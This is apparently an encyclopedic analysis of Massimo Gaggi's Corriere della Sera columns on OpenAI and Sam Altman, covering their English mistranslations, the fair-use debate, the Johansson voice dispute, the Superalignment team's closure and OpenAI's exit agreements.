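# Massimo Gaggi's Corriere della Sera columns on ChatGPT, OpenAI and the AI race

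## Massimo Gaggi, his newspaper and the company he wrote about

Massimo Gaggi is an Italian journalist and a columnist for the *Corriere della Sera*, the Milan daily that many regard as Italy's newspaper of record. He was its correspondent in the United States for about two decades, and from there he wrote about OpenAI, the Californian company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. ChatGPT is a chatbot and the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing material. Gaggi's columns are of interest outside Italy for his opinion of Altman, which soured over about fifteen months, and for his argument that self-regulation, meaning limits that companies set and enforce on themselves, cannot keep AI companies in check.

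### Career, books and readers

Gaggi was also once the Corriere's deputy editor. His American posting ran from 2004 to early 2025, according to *Massimo Gaggi*, a note from the Sicilian book festival Taobuk. He came to AI from economics and politics. An earlier biography, also titled *Massimo Gaggi*, from the Council for the United States and Italy (Consiusa), starts his list of books with a 2006 essay on the end of the middle class, written with Edoardo Narduzzi. *Homo premium*, on technology and inequality, followed in 2018, then *Crack America* in 2020 and a book on Joe Biden in 2022.

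Judging by its title, Gaggi's book closest to the subject of the columns is *Profeti, oligarchi e spie* ("Prophets, oligarchs and spies"). He wrote it with Franco Bernabè, a former chief executive of the oil company Eni and of Telecom Italia, and Feltrinelli published it. The Consiusa biography does not include it, so it probably came out after 2022. On 1 April 2025, the Corriere gave away Gaggi's booklet on Elon Musk, *Chi è veramente Musk* ("Who Musk really is"), with the paper, as announced in MOW's *Davvero il governo italiano può fidarsi di Elon Musk*.

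An interview from before the 2020 presidential election gives some idea of how Gaggi saw American companies before ChatGPT. In *US election seen from Italy*, Willis Sparks asked him about Italian anger at the United States during the pandemic. Gaggi answered that the deeper transatlantic difference was institutional, in that the United States is used to leaving companies a lot of responsibility in politically important areas. He said American firms had given Italian hospitals a good deal of help, but Italians hardly noticed because the donations were private and had no government backing.

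The Corriere was founded in 1876 and belongs to the publisher RCS MediaGroup. Its politics are moderate. Its traditional readers are the business and financial classes of Lombardy, but it has long been a national paper. Average circulation was about 246,000 copies in May 2023, roughly a third of its level in the late 1980s, and the website had about 2.4 million readers a day in 2019. Gaggi was therefore writing for a large general readership with money and influence, and probably few of them were AI specialists. His publisher, like other newspaper publishers, also has a stake in one of his subjects, the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

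### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

The columns are short and Gaggi gets through OpenAI's history in a few half-sentences, so it helps to have the dates in order.

A group that included Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and to ensure that it benefits all of humanity. The research soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit's board. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in the subsidiary that year and announced a much larger investment in January 2023.

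OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The company's website had 304 million visits that December, according to figures from the web-traffic firm Similarweb in Il Piccolo's *L'Intelligenza non è Artificiale* (2023). More than 3.5 million of them, a little over one per cent, came from Italy. That was still enough to start an intense argument in the Italian press about the quality of the program's answers and how AI would affect schools and jobs.

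On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and by 22 November (the date given on the news site Affaritaliani's *Sam Altman* page) the company had announced an agreement for his return. All but one of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Some of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members work on risks from AI.

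People still disputed whether a charity could properly turn into a business of this kind. Musk, who had left OpenAI years before, sued, and in May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected his case. Il Foglio reported that he lost only because he had sued too late, so the verdict helped OpenAI as it prepared to list its shares but did not settle whether a charity could properly make this change. Public rules came after much of this had happened. The European Union adopted the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, in 2024 and is applying it in stages.

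### The columns

Most of what Gaggi wrote about AI is behind the Corriere's paywall, but five relevant columns are free to read in full. Four are on Watching America, a website that translates foreign commentary on the United States into English and prints the original underneath. The Italian policy foundation Astrid hosts the fifth, in Italian only.

- 9 February 2023, *Intelligenza artificiale: ecco le due facce* ("Artificial intelligence: here are its two faces"). In Gaggi's *The 2 Faces of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), to use the English title, the subject is OpenAI's path from philanthropic foundation to Microsoft's partner. He credits Altman with sincere ethical concern and concludes that this is not enough.
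- 23 November 2023, *AI, il genio smarrito e la terza utopia* ("AI, the lost genius and the third utopia"). Altman had just got his job back. Gaggi (2023), in *AI, Misplaced Genius and the 3rd Utopia*, places OpenAI's charitable structure in a line of failed digital utopias, after the free internet of the 1990s and the social networks.
- 24 May 2024, *L'intelligenza artificiale corre, ma senza regole* ("Artificial intelligence is racing, but without rules"). The occasion was the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers. From there Gaggi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Runs outside the Rules*, goes on to training data, to the departures from OpenAI and to fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission and that courts apply case by case. It is the longest of the three columns on Altman and much the harshest.
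- 9 January 2025, *Silicon Valley, i big in ginocchio da Donald* ("Silicon Valley, the big names on their knees before Donald"). Gaggi (2025), in *Silicon Valley, i big in ginocchio da Donald*, describes technology leaders courting Donald Trump before the inauguration, and Mark Zuckerberg's decision to end fact-checking on Meta's networks. Altman and OpenAI do not come up.
- 4 June 2026, *Usa verso il 2028: techbro o theobro?* This one is about the American right after Trump. AI appears in Gaggi's *US 2028* (2026) only in passing, in a sentence about the writer Curtis Yarvin, who would replace American democracy with a monarch governing like a chief executive with an AI to rely on.

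There are long gaps between the five columns. None comes from ChatGPT's first ten weeks, so they do not show how Gaggi first reacted to it. None comes from the spring of 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country for about four weeks, though Gaggi wanted outside rules for AI and would presumably have had something to say about the block. The last two columns are nearly seventeen months apart. Gaggi wrote in May 2024 that the copyright question would need a closer look, and in January 2025 he promised to return to what happens to American competition when political connections count for more than efficiency, but neither follow-up is among the five columns.

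Anything said about Gaggi's view of Altman therefore rests on three columns, from February 2023, November 2023 and May 2024. Watching America's translators, not Gaggi, selected them. The translators look for foreign opinion about the United States, so they would have been unlikely to pick a column explaining to Italians how to use ChatGPT, if he wrote one.

Several themes of the columns already appear in the contents pages of Gaggi's *Homo premium*, a book from almost five years before ChatGPT, which the bookseller IBS has online. One chapter deals with the "marvels and dangers" of artificial intelligence, including a computer that detects cancer, another that has learned to bluff, and algorithms for justice and war. The first chapter is called "Silicon Valley, end of the fairy tale" and has a section on the regrets of Evan Williams, a co-founder of Twitter. A later section takes up the "(late)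 penitents of the digital utopia". In November 2023 Gaggi returned to both Williams and the word utopia to explain what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Another heading in the book, on monopoly as a good thing and competition as something for losers, anticipates what he wrote in January 2025 about the investor Peter Thiel and his defence of "creative monopolies". Although the headings show only the book's subjects and not its conclusions, Gaggi seems to have had much of his story about Silicon Valley ready before he applied it to OpenAI.

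### Why the Italian text comes first

English readers will mostly encounter Gaggi through Watching America. Its translations read well enough, but they contain errors at points his argument depends on.

The worst mistranslation is in the February 2023 column. In the Italian, Gaggi describes OpenAI's founders steering AI towards "utilità sociale anziché di massimizzazione del profitto", social usefulness *instead of* maximum profit. In the English, they pursue objectives that would "both benefit society and maximize profits". Mistranslating *anziché* removes the column's premise. Gaggi complains that Altman's relationship with ethics has changed, but if the founders had sought profit from the start, much less would have changed. Two sentences later, the English also omits *niente scopi di lucro*, no profit motive, leaving only a "nongovernmental organization".

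In the same passage, Gaggi quotes OpenAI as promising to align technology with the interests of humanity. The translator replaced this quotation with OpenAI's official mission statement, which refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Italian text of the column never mentions AGI, so anyone using the English version to trace when Gaggi began writing about it would get the wrong date.

In November 2023 Gaggi wrote that Altman had promised to develop a beneficial AI *senza regole esterne* (without external rules), meaning that no law or outside authority bound the company. This is the centre of his case against self-regulation. The English version mistranslates the phrase as "an unsupervised artificial intelligence", which suggests a machine that nobody is watching to an ordinary reader, and a training method that uses data without human labels to an engineer. It also turns Altman's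 wish to run fast towards AGI (*correre veloce*) into a wish to "fully embrace" it, which loses the idea of a race, and renames effective altruism "efficient altruism".

The translation errors in the May 2024 column are smaller and mostly make Gaggi sound more certain than he was. He wrote that OpenAI *avrebbe trascritto* a million hours of YouTube video. Italian journalists use that conditional form for things others have reported that they do not vouch for themselves, so it means "reportedly transcribed". In the English version, OpenAI "scraped millions of hours", which inflates the number, changes the verb and drops the "reportedly". On fair use, the translation softens his criticism. Gaggi calls the legal grey area an *alibi*, but in the English version the companies are merely "turning to" it.

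The English is sometimes the better text, though, chiefly when it quotes Americans. Gaggi calls Mira Murati OpenAI's *capo operativo*, or chief operating officer. She was its chief technology officer, and the translator corrected this without comment. After the press found out that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticize it, the Italian column has Altman reply «Non sapevo nulla, faccio correggere», roughly "I knew nothing about it, I'm having it fixed". The English gives what Altman actually posted, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." The Italian omits this admission of fault, and Gaggi goes straight on to accuse Altman of doing as he likes and apologizing afterwards.

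Quotation marks in these columns can enclose a loose Italian paraphrase of something said in English. In each of the three columns on Altman, the translators noted that they could not trace one quotation. The first is from the conditions that OpenAI supposedly set for users of its software, and the second describes OpenAI as belonging to "the citizens of the world". In the third, near the end of the May 2024 column, Altman says that AI will happen whether you like it or not. Gaggi uses this remark as evidence that Altman had returned to the ordinary culture of Silicon Valley, but without an English original it is safer to read it as Gaggi's summary of Altman's attitude than as Altman's words.

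## How the columns explain AI and the competition among companies

Gaggi's columns explain a good deal about who runs the AI companies and what those people want, but very little about the software. In February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Gaggi described it as extraordinary and problematic but did not explain that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. That explanation would have helped readers understand his main worry about the program, that it could produce new and more believable conspiracy theories, because a system that picks likely words can write falsehoods as fluently as facts. In May 2024 Gaggi described OpenAI's latest model as "multimodal" without explaining that it handles text, images and sound together.

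The February 2023 column has little room for explanation, since it is only a little over 300 words long and spends most of them on OpenAI's history. The later columns don't provide that explanation either. In January 2025, for instance, Gaggi describes AI as a force that technology investors expect to transform politics.

Gaggi goes into only one technical matter, training data, which is the text, images, sound and video from which an AI model learns. In May 2024 he explained that the companies needed good material, had used up much of what was online and would find it harder and harder to get more. He was interested in who owned the material. *La chat cattiva che scaccia quella buona* (2024), an opinion piece in Corriere della Sera from that February, covers what the material is for, presenting training data as essential to how ChatGPT works and to the quality of its answers. It also says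 that about 90 per cent of leading newspapers had started to block the programs that collect text for chatbots.

### From DALL-E 2 to ChatGPT

Gaggi's account of the race begins with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes images from written descriptions. Gaggi wrote that when Altman launched it in 2022, Altman imposed restrictions to prevent abuses ranging from disinformation to pornography. Less scrupulous start-ups then adopted similar software with no limits, and many artists preferred it because it gave them more freedom. Altman launched ChatGPT "to return to pole position". The story suggests that a company that restrains itself will lose customers to less restrained competitors, and it leads into Gaggi's verdict on self-regulation.

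He is right about the restrictions. OpenAI gave people access to DALL-E 2 gradually from April 2022, kept a waiting list until late September and refused many kinds of request.

The start-ups without limits are harder to identify because Gaggi names none. The best fit is Stability AI, which released its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Anyone could download the program and run it at home. Its licence forbade harmful uses, and it came with a filter for explicit images, though users could switch the filter off. "No limits" is therefore somewhat exaggerated for Stability AI. It is wrong for Midjourney, the other popular rival, which kept its program on its own servers and blocked certain words.

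Gaggi offers no evidence of what artists preferred. Some surely did want fewer rules, but others had different reasons to leave DALL-E 2: Stable Diffusion was free and users could modify it, and plenty of people liked the look of Midjourney's pictures. Many artists wanted nothing to do with any of these programs. In January 2023, about four weeks before the column, three of them sued Stability AI and Midjourney over the use of their work as training data. Gaggi describes artists in the column only as customers choosing between tools, but by May 2024 he was writing about creative people as the owners of what the companies were taking.

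The weakest part of Gaggi's explanation is the link between the image generators and ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote text, so it was unlikely to win back illustrators who had switched to Midjourney. It also came from a series of language models that OpenAI had been developing since 2018. Rivalry does seem to have affected the timing, though. Six days before Gaggi's column, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that some OpenAI executives had worried that other companies would release their own chatbots first. Gaggi was therefore probably right that OpenAI was racing, but its rivals were probably companies developing chatbots rather than image generators.

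OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to refuse many requests. Disinformation researchers soon found that its safeguards were easy to get around, but OpenAI had not dropped them to catch up. At most, Gaggi's example shows a cautious company losing some users. An argument about a race would need evidence that competition made that company less cautious, which the example does not provide.

### Google, YouTube and fair use

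By May 2024, the rival in Gaggi's columns was Google. He opens by writing that Altman confirmed OpenAI's supremacy by presenting its multimodal model 24 hours before Google's own announcements, with Google once more in pursuit. He is right about the timing, since OpenAI showed GPT-4o on 13 May and Google's annual developer conference began the next day. But announcing a day earlier is a publicity success and little evidence of whose technology is ahead. Google had already presented a multimodal model, Gemini, the previous December.

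Gaggi then turns from the Johansson dispute to training data. Mira Murati of OpenAI had told The Wall Street Journal that she did not know whether OpenAI had used YouTube videos to train Sora, its text-to-video program. Gaggi says that The New York Times "refreshed her memory" with an investigation by five reporters, who reported that OpenAI, short of good text, had transcribed a million hours of YouTube video. YouTube protested that this broke its terms of service. Gaggi adds that YouTube's owner, Google, was doing the same thing to train its own AI, and that people who run YouTube channels have rights too.

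This is a fair summary of a bad situation, except that it conflates GPT-4 and Sora. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed the speech in the videos and used the text to train GPT-4, a language model. That doesn't establish whether Sora was trained on the footage itself, which is what Murati was asked.

The dates are a bigger problem for Gaggi's explanation. He writes that competition was becoming more and more heated and that the companies were therefore using the grey area of fair use to take everything. But according to the same investigation, OpenAI ran short of text in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT and before there was much of a public race. It wanted more text because models improve when they train on more of it, and it would have wanted more even with fewer rivals. Competition may still explain why Google did not object more strongly, though it had good reason to.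 The New York Times reported that some people at Google knew what OpenAI was doing and kept quiet because Google was transcribing videos too.

Gaggi also gets fair use wrong. He defines it as the use of everything online, "allowed if it is not exploited for commercial purposes". US law has no such condition. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
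- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the market for the original.

A commercial purpose weighs against fair use but does not rule it out. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", made for sale, could be fair use. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Google, a for-profit company, had made fair use of millions of books by scanning them to make them searchable.

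The mistake undercuts Gaggi's argument. OpenAI sells subscriptions, so under his definition it would be breaking the law, and there would be no grey area. The grey area exists because commercial use is sometimes fair and nobody knew in 2024 how judges would treat AI training. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco, ruling two days apart, decided largely for AI companies that had trained on books. One found Anthropic's training fair but not its collection of pirated copies. The other ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not shown enough harm to their market, but warned that such training would be illegal in many other cases. Neither treated the companies' profit motive as decisive. YouTube's complaint about its terms of service concerns breach of contract rather than copyright.

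Gaggi expected the companies to suffer for this in the end, because disregarding copyright would reduce the supply of good material for their models. The blocking that the Corriere's opinion piece describes was one way this could happen. The companies had also begun to pay for material, though Gaggi writes as if they were only taking it. Two days before his column, OpenAI announced a licensing agreement with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal.

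### Competition and political favour

In January 2025 Gaggi turns to what the technology bosses wanted from Donald Trump, or feared from him. Jeff Bezos wanted contracts for his space company, Blue Origin. Trump had threatened Mark Zuckerberg with life in prison if he used his networks to help Kamala Harris. Google faced a possible break-up, which officials under Joe Biden had sought. Gaggi suspects that behind these individual motives the bosses share a belief that AI will change politics as thoroughly as it has changed production and communication, and a wish to help direct that change.

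He then asks what happens to the American economy if political closeness matters more than efficiency. He links this question to Peter Thiel's view that competition is a waste when a technology is advanced and expensive to develop.

In the two earlier columns, Gaggi blames competition for rewarding unscrupulous start-ups and pushing OpenAI and Google into taking other people's work. Now he is afraid of losing that competition. The two positions are compatible if he thinks markets need rules that bind both companies and presidents. He may well think so, but he does not explain how the positions fit together.

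No one else could have settled his question in January 2025 either. The visits to Mar-a-Lago showed that executives thought Trump's favour worth having, but not that it decided which company had the better model. Twelve days later, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to 500 billion dollars on data centres for OpenAI. Elon Musk, whom Gaggi had described as an aspiring co-president, said publicly that the backers did not have the money. Altman evidently saw some value in being close to the president, but Musk, the rival closest to Trump, could not keep him out.

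### The columns beside other Italian coverage

The Corriere was publishing far more about AI by this time. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Perception* (Lupano and Orrù 2025) includes a chapter by Orrù on 12,253 articles that five Italian newspapers published between 2019 and 2023. The Corriere published 762 of them in 2022 and 1,536 in 2023, though some have little to do with AI because Orrù also searched for "cybersecurity". Orrù ranked the words that appeared much more often in these articles than in Italian news generally. "OpenAI" came 16th, "Musk" 43rd and "Altman" 51st, while "ethics" was near the bottom of the top hundred. Many other Italian journalists, like Gaggi, wrote about AI through its companies and founders.

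The tone of Italian press coverage changed as well. Spillare, Bonazzi and Degli Esposti (2024), in *AI Imaginaries and Narratives in the Italian Public Discourse*, compared 99 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with 435 from the six months after. Utopian articles fell from 61 to 44 per cent of the total, dystopian ones rose from 18 to 25 per cent, and the share that discussed regulation doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Gaggi's call for outside rules in February 2023 was part of this wider change, though Spillare and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute it to ChatGPT alone. Their study is of little use for the Corriere itself, since only 13 of the articles came from it, all from after the launch.

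A better source on the Corriere is *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026), published by the Hermes Center, an Italian digital-rights association. It covers 563 articles from the print editions of four dailies, published between May and mid-August 2024. Two hundred are from the Corriere, all from 1 May to 3 July, and the others are from Il Sole 24 Ore, la Repubblica and Il Giornale. (The totals given for each paper add up to 562.) Carrer and Chiusi recorded each article's section, page, type and author, the companies and institutions it mentioned, its keywords and its dominant frame, meaning the angle from which it presented AI, such as business opportunity or threat to jobs.

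The researchers had hoped to cover a full year, but the newspapers' archives made that impractical. For la Repubblica and Il Giornale, they had to go through paper copies in libraries in Milan and Udine. They left out supplements and anything published only online, and they warn against applying the results to the Italian press as a whole. Many of their main findings are judgements supported by quotations, without a count of how many articles fit them. The Hermes Center campaigns on digital rights, so it was likely to notice when critics of surveillance were missing.

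Carrer and Chiusi found that 38 per cent of the Corriere's items ran in the economics sections, and that the companies mentioned most were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. Much of the comment came from executives, consultants and entrepreneurs, and none came from people harmed by an AI system or from the organisations that defend them. The benefits of AI were usually concrete, such as a new medicine or a faster insurance claim, even when the only evidence was the seller's own claim. The risks were mostly hypothetical or philosophical. The main exception was copyright, where newspapers are among the injured parties. Across all four papers, three articles in four did not mention AI's effect on work, and 97 per cent did not mention its effect on the climate.

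The study mentions Gaggi once, in a footnote to the Corriere chapter. The footnote refers to an editorial, separate from the five free-to-read columns, in which he called existential risks a thing of the past and said people should worry about less apocalyptic but more real dangers, such as new synthetic viruses and disinformation. Carrer and Chiusi single this out as going against the newspaper's general line. It does so only in part, since disinformation was already doing harm in 2024 but a virus designed with AI was still a future danger.

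Gaggi's column of 24 May 2024 is from the same two months and is a better exception. In it he writes about things that had already happened to a performer, people with YouTube channels and former OpenAI staff, and he blames a named company for them. He also scorns Altman's attitude that AI will happen whether people like it or not. In the same weeks, according to Carrer and Chiusi, the Corriere was quoting its own publisher, Urbano Cairo, as saying that technology and progress cannot be stopped.

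In other ways the column is typical. The harms it discusses mostly concern rights in creative work, the one kind of damage the newspapers already took seriously. It features only American companies, their executives and a film star, and quotes no independent researchers or YouTube creators.

The column is also typical in not mentioning the AI Act. The headline says AI is racing "without rules", and Gaggi ends by noting that Altman keeps asking for some. Three days earlier, on 21 May, EU governments had given final approval to the Act, which, among much else, makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data. Carrer and Chiusi found the same habit in all four newspapers, where writers and interviewees kept calling for unspecified "rules" as though no legislation existed. Among the Corriere's keywords, "rules" and "regulation" came up 22 times and "AI Act"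 seven. The study misdates the law, putting the final approval on 24 May and treating the whole period as following its entry into force, which came on 1 August. But the approval did fall within the period, so the newspapers had an obvious occasion to explain the law.

Gaggi had some excuse, since he was writing from the United States about an American company and the law did not yet bind anyone. He certainly knew that Europe regulates technology. In January 2025 he predicted conflict between Washington and Brussels over the web rules that the European Union had adopted and America had not. His subject was social media, and again he did not mention the AI Act.

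## How Gaggi's opinion of Sam Altman changed

Gaggi had a reason to speak well of Altman in February 2023, when he was arguing that self-regulation is not enough "even when pursued sincerely and with determination as in Altman's case". If he had portrayed Altman as a bad chief executive, readers could have supposed that replacing him would solve the problem. By May 2024, Gaggi no longer wrote about Altman as a decent chief executive.

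### February and November 2023

The English version of the February column contains one complaint about Altman, that his "relationship with ethics has changed". The Italian is *il suo rapporto con l'etica*, and *suo* can mean either "his" or "its". The subject of the previous sentence is "Sam Altman's company", so Gaggi more likely meant that OpenAI's relationship with ethics had changed. He goes on to describe Microsoft's arrival and the new commercial subsidiary, then writes that Altman *continued* to show ethical sensitivity.

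To illustrate OpenAI's early principles, Gaggi quotes a ban on licensees using its software to influence politics or election campaigns, or for inquiries into people's access to credit, jobs and other essential services. Watching America's translator could not trace the quotation, but the first half is close to a rule that OpenAI (2021) published when it dropped the waiting list for its language model GPT-3. The rule banned content "attempting to influence the political process or to be used for campaigning purposes".

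The source of the second half is harder to identify. The closest match is in a 2024 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which is too late to be Gaggi's source. It forbids high-stakes automated decisions about credit, employment and essential services, among other things. Gaggi may have been paraphrasing older rules that OpenAI was about to replace. Six days after his column, OpenAI merged its separate rules on uses and content into one document, according to the change log in an unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023).

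Gaggi presents these rules as part of OpenAI's charitable beginnings in 2015, but it had no software to license then. It began selling access to its language models in 2020, a year after it set up the for-profit subsidiary, so the bans he cites as signs of the old idealism came from the commercial company.

In November 2023 Gaggi wrote very little about Altman's character. He described Altman as the founder who "returns victorious" and without whom OpenAI would have been an empty shell. He no longer called Altman "sincere", but he also did not side with the directors who had dismissed him, whose philosophy he called ideologically rigid. He left it to the new board to investigate whether the company had betrayed its ethical commitments.

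The law firm WilmerHale finished that investigation in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It added that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Gaggi does not mention this result in May 2024. He writes that the directors had accused Altman of betraying the company's ethical principles, but their public statement had questioned his honesty, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Gaggi does not discuss that accusation in any of the three columns.

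### The voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's

In November 2023 Gaggi wrote that Altman had given OpenAI its charitable structure because he had seen what became of companies like Google and Facebook. By May 2024 he wrote that Altman increasingly resembled Mark Zuckerberg, whose "bulldozer" motto was to move fast and break things. He claimed that since getting his job back, Altman had greatly reduced or even abolished the precautions he had promised.

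His first piece of evidence is Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices. Many people thought it sounded like Johansson, who voices an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Gaggi first calls the two voices "identical", then describes Sky as an attempt to imitate her. He writes that OpenAI used it "despite a double refusal" from the actress, and that Altman gave himself away by posting the single word "her" on the day of the launch.

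OpenAI denied imitating her. It gave its dates in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024):

- 10 May 2023: the casting call goes out, and more than 400 actors apply within a week.
- June and July 2023: the five chosen actors, including Sky's, record in San Francisco.
- 11 September 2023: Altman speaks to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declines a week later.
- 25 September 2023: the five voices go into ChatGPT.
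- 10 May 2024: Altman asks Johansson's team whether she might reconsider, three days before OpenAI presents GPT-4o.
- 19 May 2024: OpenAI withdraws Sky.

Independent evidence supports the most important part of this. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* is based on documents, interviews with people involved in the casting and the actress's first voice test, which sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film. Joanne Jang, who ran the project, said that Mira Murati alone made the decisions and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting. Jang and the agent both had an interest in saying so, but the recordings are hard to dismiss.

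Gaggi therefore has the sequence wrong. OpenAI had recorded Sky before Altman first approached Johansson, and people had been using the voice for almost eight months when he approached her again. The "double refusal" is doubtful too. In *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game*, an Atlantic article, Warzel (2024) relates the account from Johansson's side, in which Altman asked her to reconsider but the two never spoke before the launch. By that account, she refused once and the second request went unanswered. Gaggi also writes that Altman apologized within hours of the presentation, but the apology came a week later.

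To his credit, Gaggi reports The Washington Post's findings and admits that the case is disputed. He is also right that the "her" post did not help Altman. The lawyer Mark Humphrey told The Washington Post that the post and the approaches to Johansson would both count against OpenAI in court. Mitch Glazier, head of the American record companies' association, compared the dispute to one from the 1980s, in which the singer Bette Midler refused to appear in a Ford advertisement, Ford hired an impersonator and Midler won in court. The actress who voiced Sky was using her own voice and was hired before OpenAI approached Johansson. She was therefore not a substitute hired after Johansson refused, though somebody at OpenAI could still have liked her voice because it resembled Johansson's.

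The two sides also disagree about why OpenAI withdrew the voice. Johansson said that OpenAI agreed to do so "reluctantly" after letters from her lawyers, as Fortune (2024) reported. Altman said he was acting out of respect for her and was sorry that OpenAI had not communicated better, but he did not apologize for the voice.

### Sutskever and the Superalignment team

Gaggi's next piece of evidence is the departure of Ilya Sutskever, whom he calls the "father of ChatGPT" and the leader of the plot against Altman. Calling Sutskever the father gives him too much credit. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and did a great deal to steer it towards large language models, but Alec Radford led the work on the first GPT model, and John Schulman led the team that turned a later one into ChatGPT.

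"Leader" is a more accurate description of Sutskever. He told Altman of his dismissal on a video call, and it later emerged that he had written a long memo against Altman for the other directors. But it took four directors to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever changed sides within three days, saying he regretted his part in the dismissal.

When Sutskever left OpenAI on 14 May 2024, he said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues. Altman called him one of the greatest minds of their generation. Gaggi mentions neither statement. Departing executives tend to be polite, and Sutskever soon founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, to develop safe AI without commercial pressure. His departure fits Gaggi's account, but it is weak evidence that Altman had abandoned precautions.

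Jan Leike would have been a much better witness. He had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned the same week, and then wrote publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products", as Windows Central reported. Gaggi, writing a week later, doesn't mention him and describes OpenAI's critics as scientists bound to silence for life, even though one of the most senior of them had already spoken up.

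The column says the Superalignment team's task was to make OpenAI's public products safe, but other teams did that. OpenAI set up Superalignment in July 2023 to work out how people could control future AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in the week of Gaggi's column that the team never received that share. This broken promise would have supported Gaggi's argument better than the team's closure.

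Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* attributes the team's closure to a run of departures, including those of both leaders, so Altman did not simply abolish a working team. OpenAI said it was moving the remaining members into its other research groups so that safety would be part of more of its work, and that Schulman would take charge of alignment. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Three months later Schulman also left, for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

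### The exit agreements

Gaggi's best-supported point concerns the exit agreements. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an investigation for the news site Vox, revealed that departing staff could not even acknowledge that they had promised not to criticize OpenAI. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

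Altman replied the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He denied having known about the clause, but admitted that it should not have been in any document and called the episode embarrassing. Gaggi does not mention Altman's claim that OpenAI had never carried out the threat, though the threat could still frighten people. In a second article, Piper described two cases in which former employees had seven days to sign, and a third person who refused and then heard that OpenAI could stop him from selling his equity.

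That second article came out on 22 May, two days before the column, and contains something more damaging to Altman than anything Gaggi used. Vox published company documents from 10 April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity and, as Business Insider reported, carry Altman's signature. Gizmodo took them to suggest that Altman did know. The signature does not prove that he lied, since he may not have read every clause, but it makes "I did not know" much harder to believe. Even if he didn't know, he had signed documents granting powers he later said should never have existed.

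Gaggi also missed some news in Altman's favour. On 23 May OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity if they spoke out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released most of those who had signed it. The statement Quartz quotes excepted agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other. Gaggi's column appeared the next day, so he may not have had time to include the news.

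### "Whether you like it or not"

In the English version of the column, Altman says that AI will happen whether you like it or not, but the translator added the words "he said". In the Italian, the remark follows a colon after "the dominant culture in Silicon Valley", so it reads most naturally as that culture's motto.

Gaggi probably took the phrase from Warzel. Three days earlier, also writing about the Johansson dispute, Warzel had summed up the AI companies' philosophy in almost the same words: "This is happening, whether you like it or not." But Gaggi does not name him, and the phrase is common enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

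Warzel does quote real remarks by Altman. Altman told Ross Andersen, another writer for The Atlantic, that people in liberal democracies were better off cheering for OpenAI than for authoritarian governments. He also told Congress that the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far vastly outweighed the risks. Altman expresses confidence in both remarks, but he doesn't dismiss the public's wishes as he does in the supposed quotation.

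### The case for Altman

A defender of Altman could fairly say that Gaggi mistook two bad weeks for a change in Altman's character. OpenAI had not hired someone to imitate Johansson after she turned it down, and it withdrew the threat to former employees' equity within a week of the first report.

When Gaggi claims that Altman had reduced or abolished his precautions since returning, he also leaves out the new ones. In December 2023 OpenAI published procedures for testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. In March 2024 it held back a program that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, because of the risk of misuse. Sora was still available only to selected testers when Gaggi wrote.

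Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI could not have raised the money it needed without a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Gaggi had more or less accepted this in February 2023, when he wrote that philanthropy was not enough to pay for complex research.

These points are a good answer to the word "abolished", but a weaker one to "reduced", given Leike's resignation and the computing power that the Superalignment team never got. They do not address the signature of April 2023.

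### Later evidence about Altman's candour

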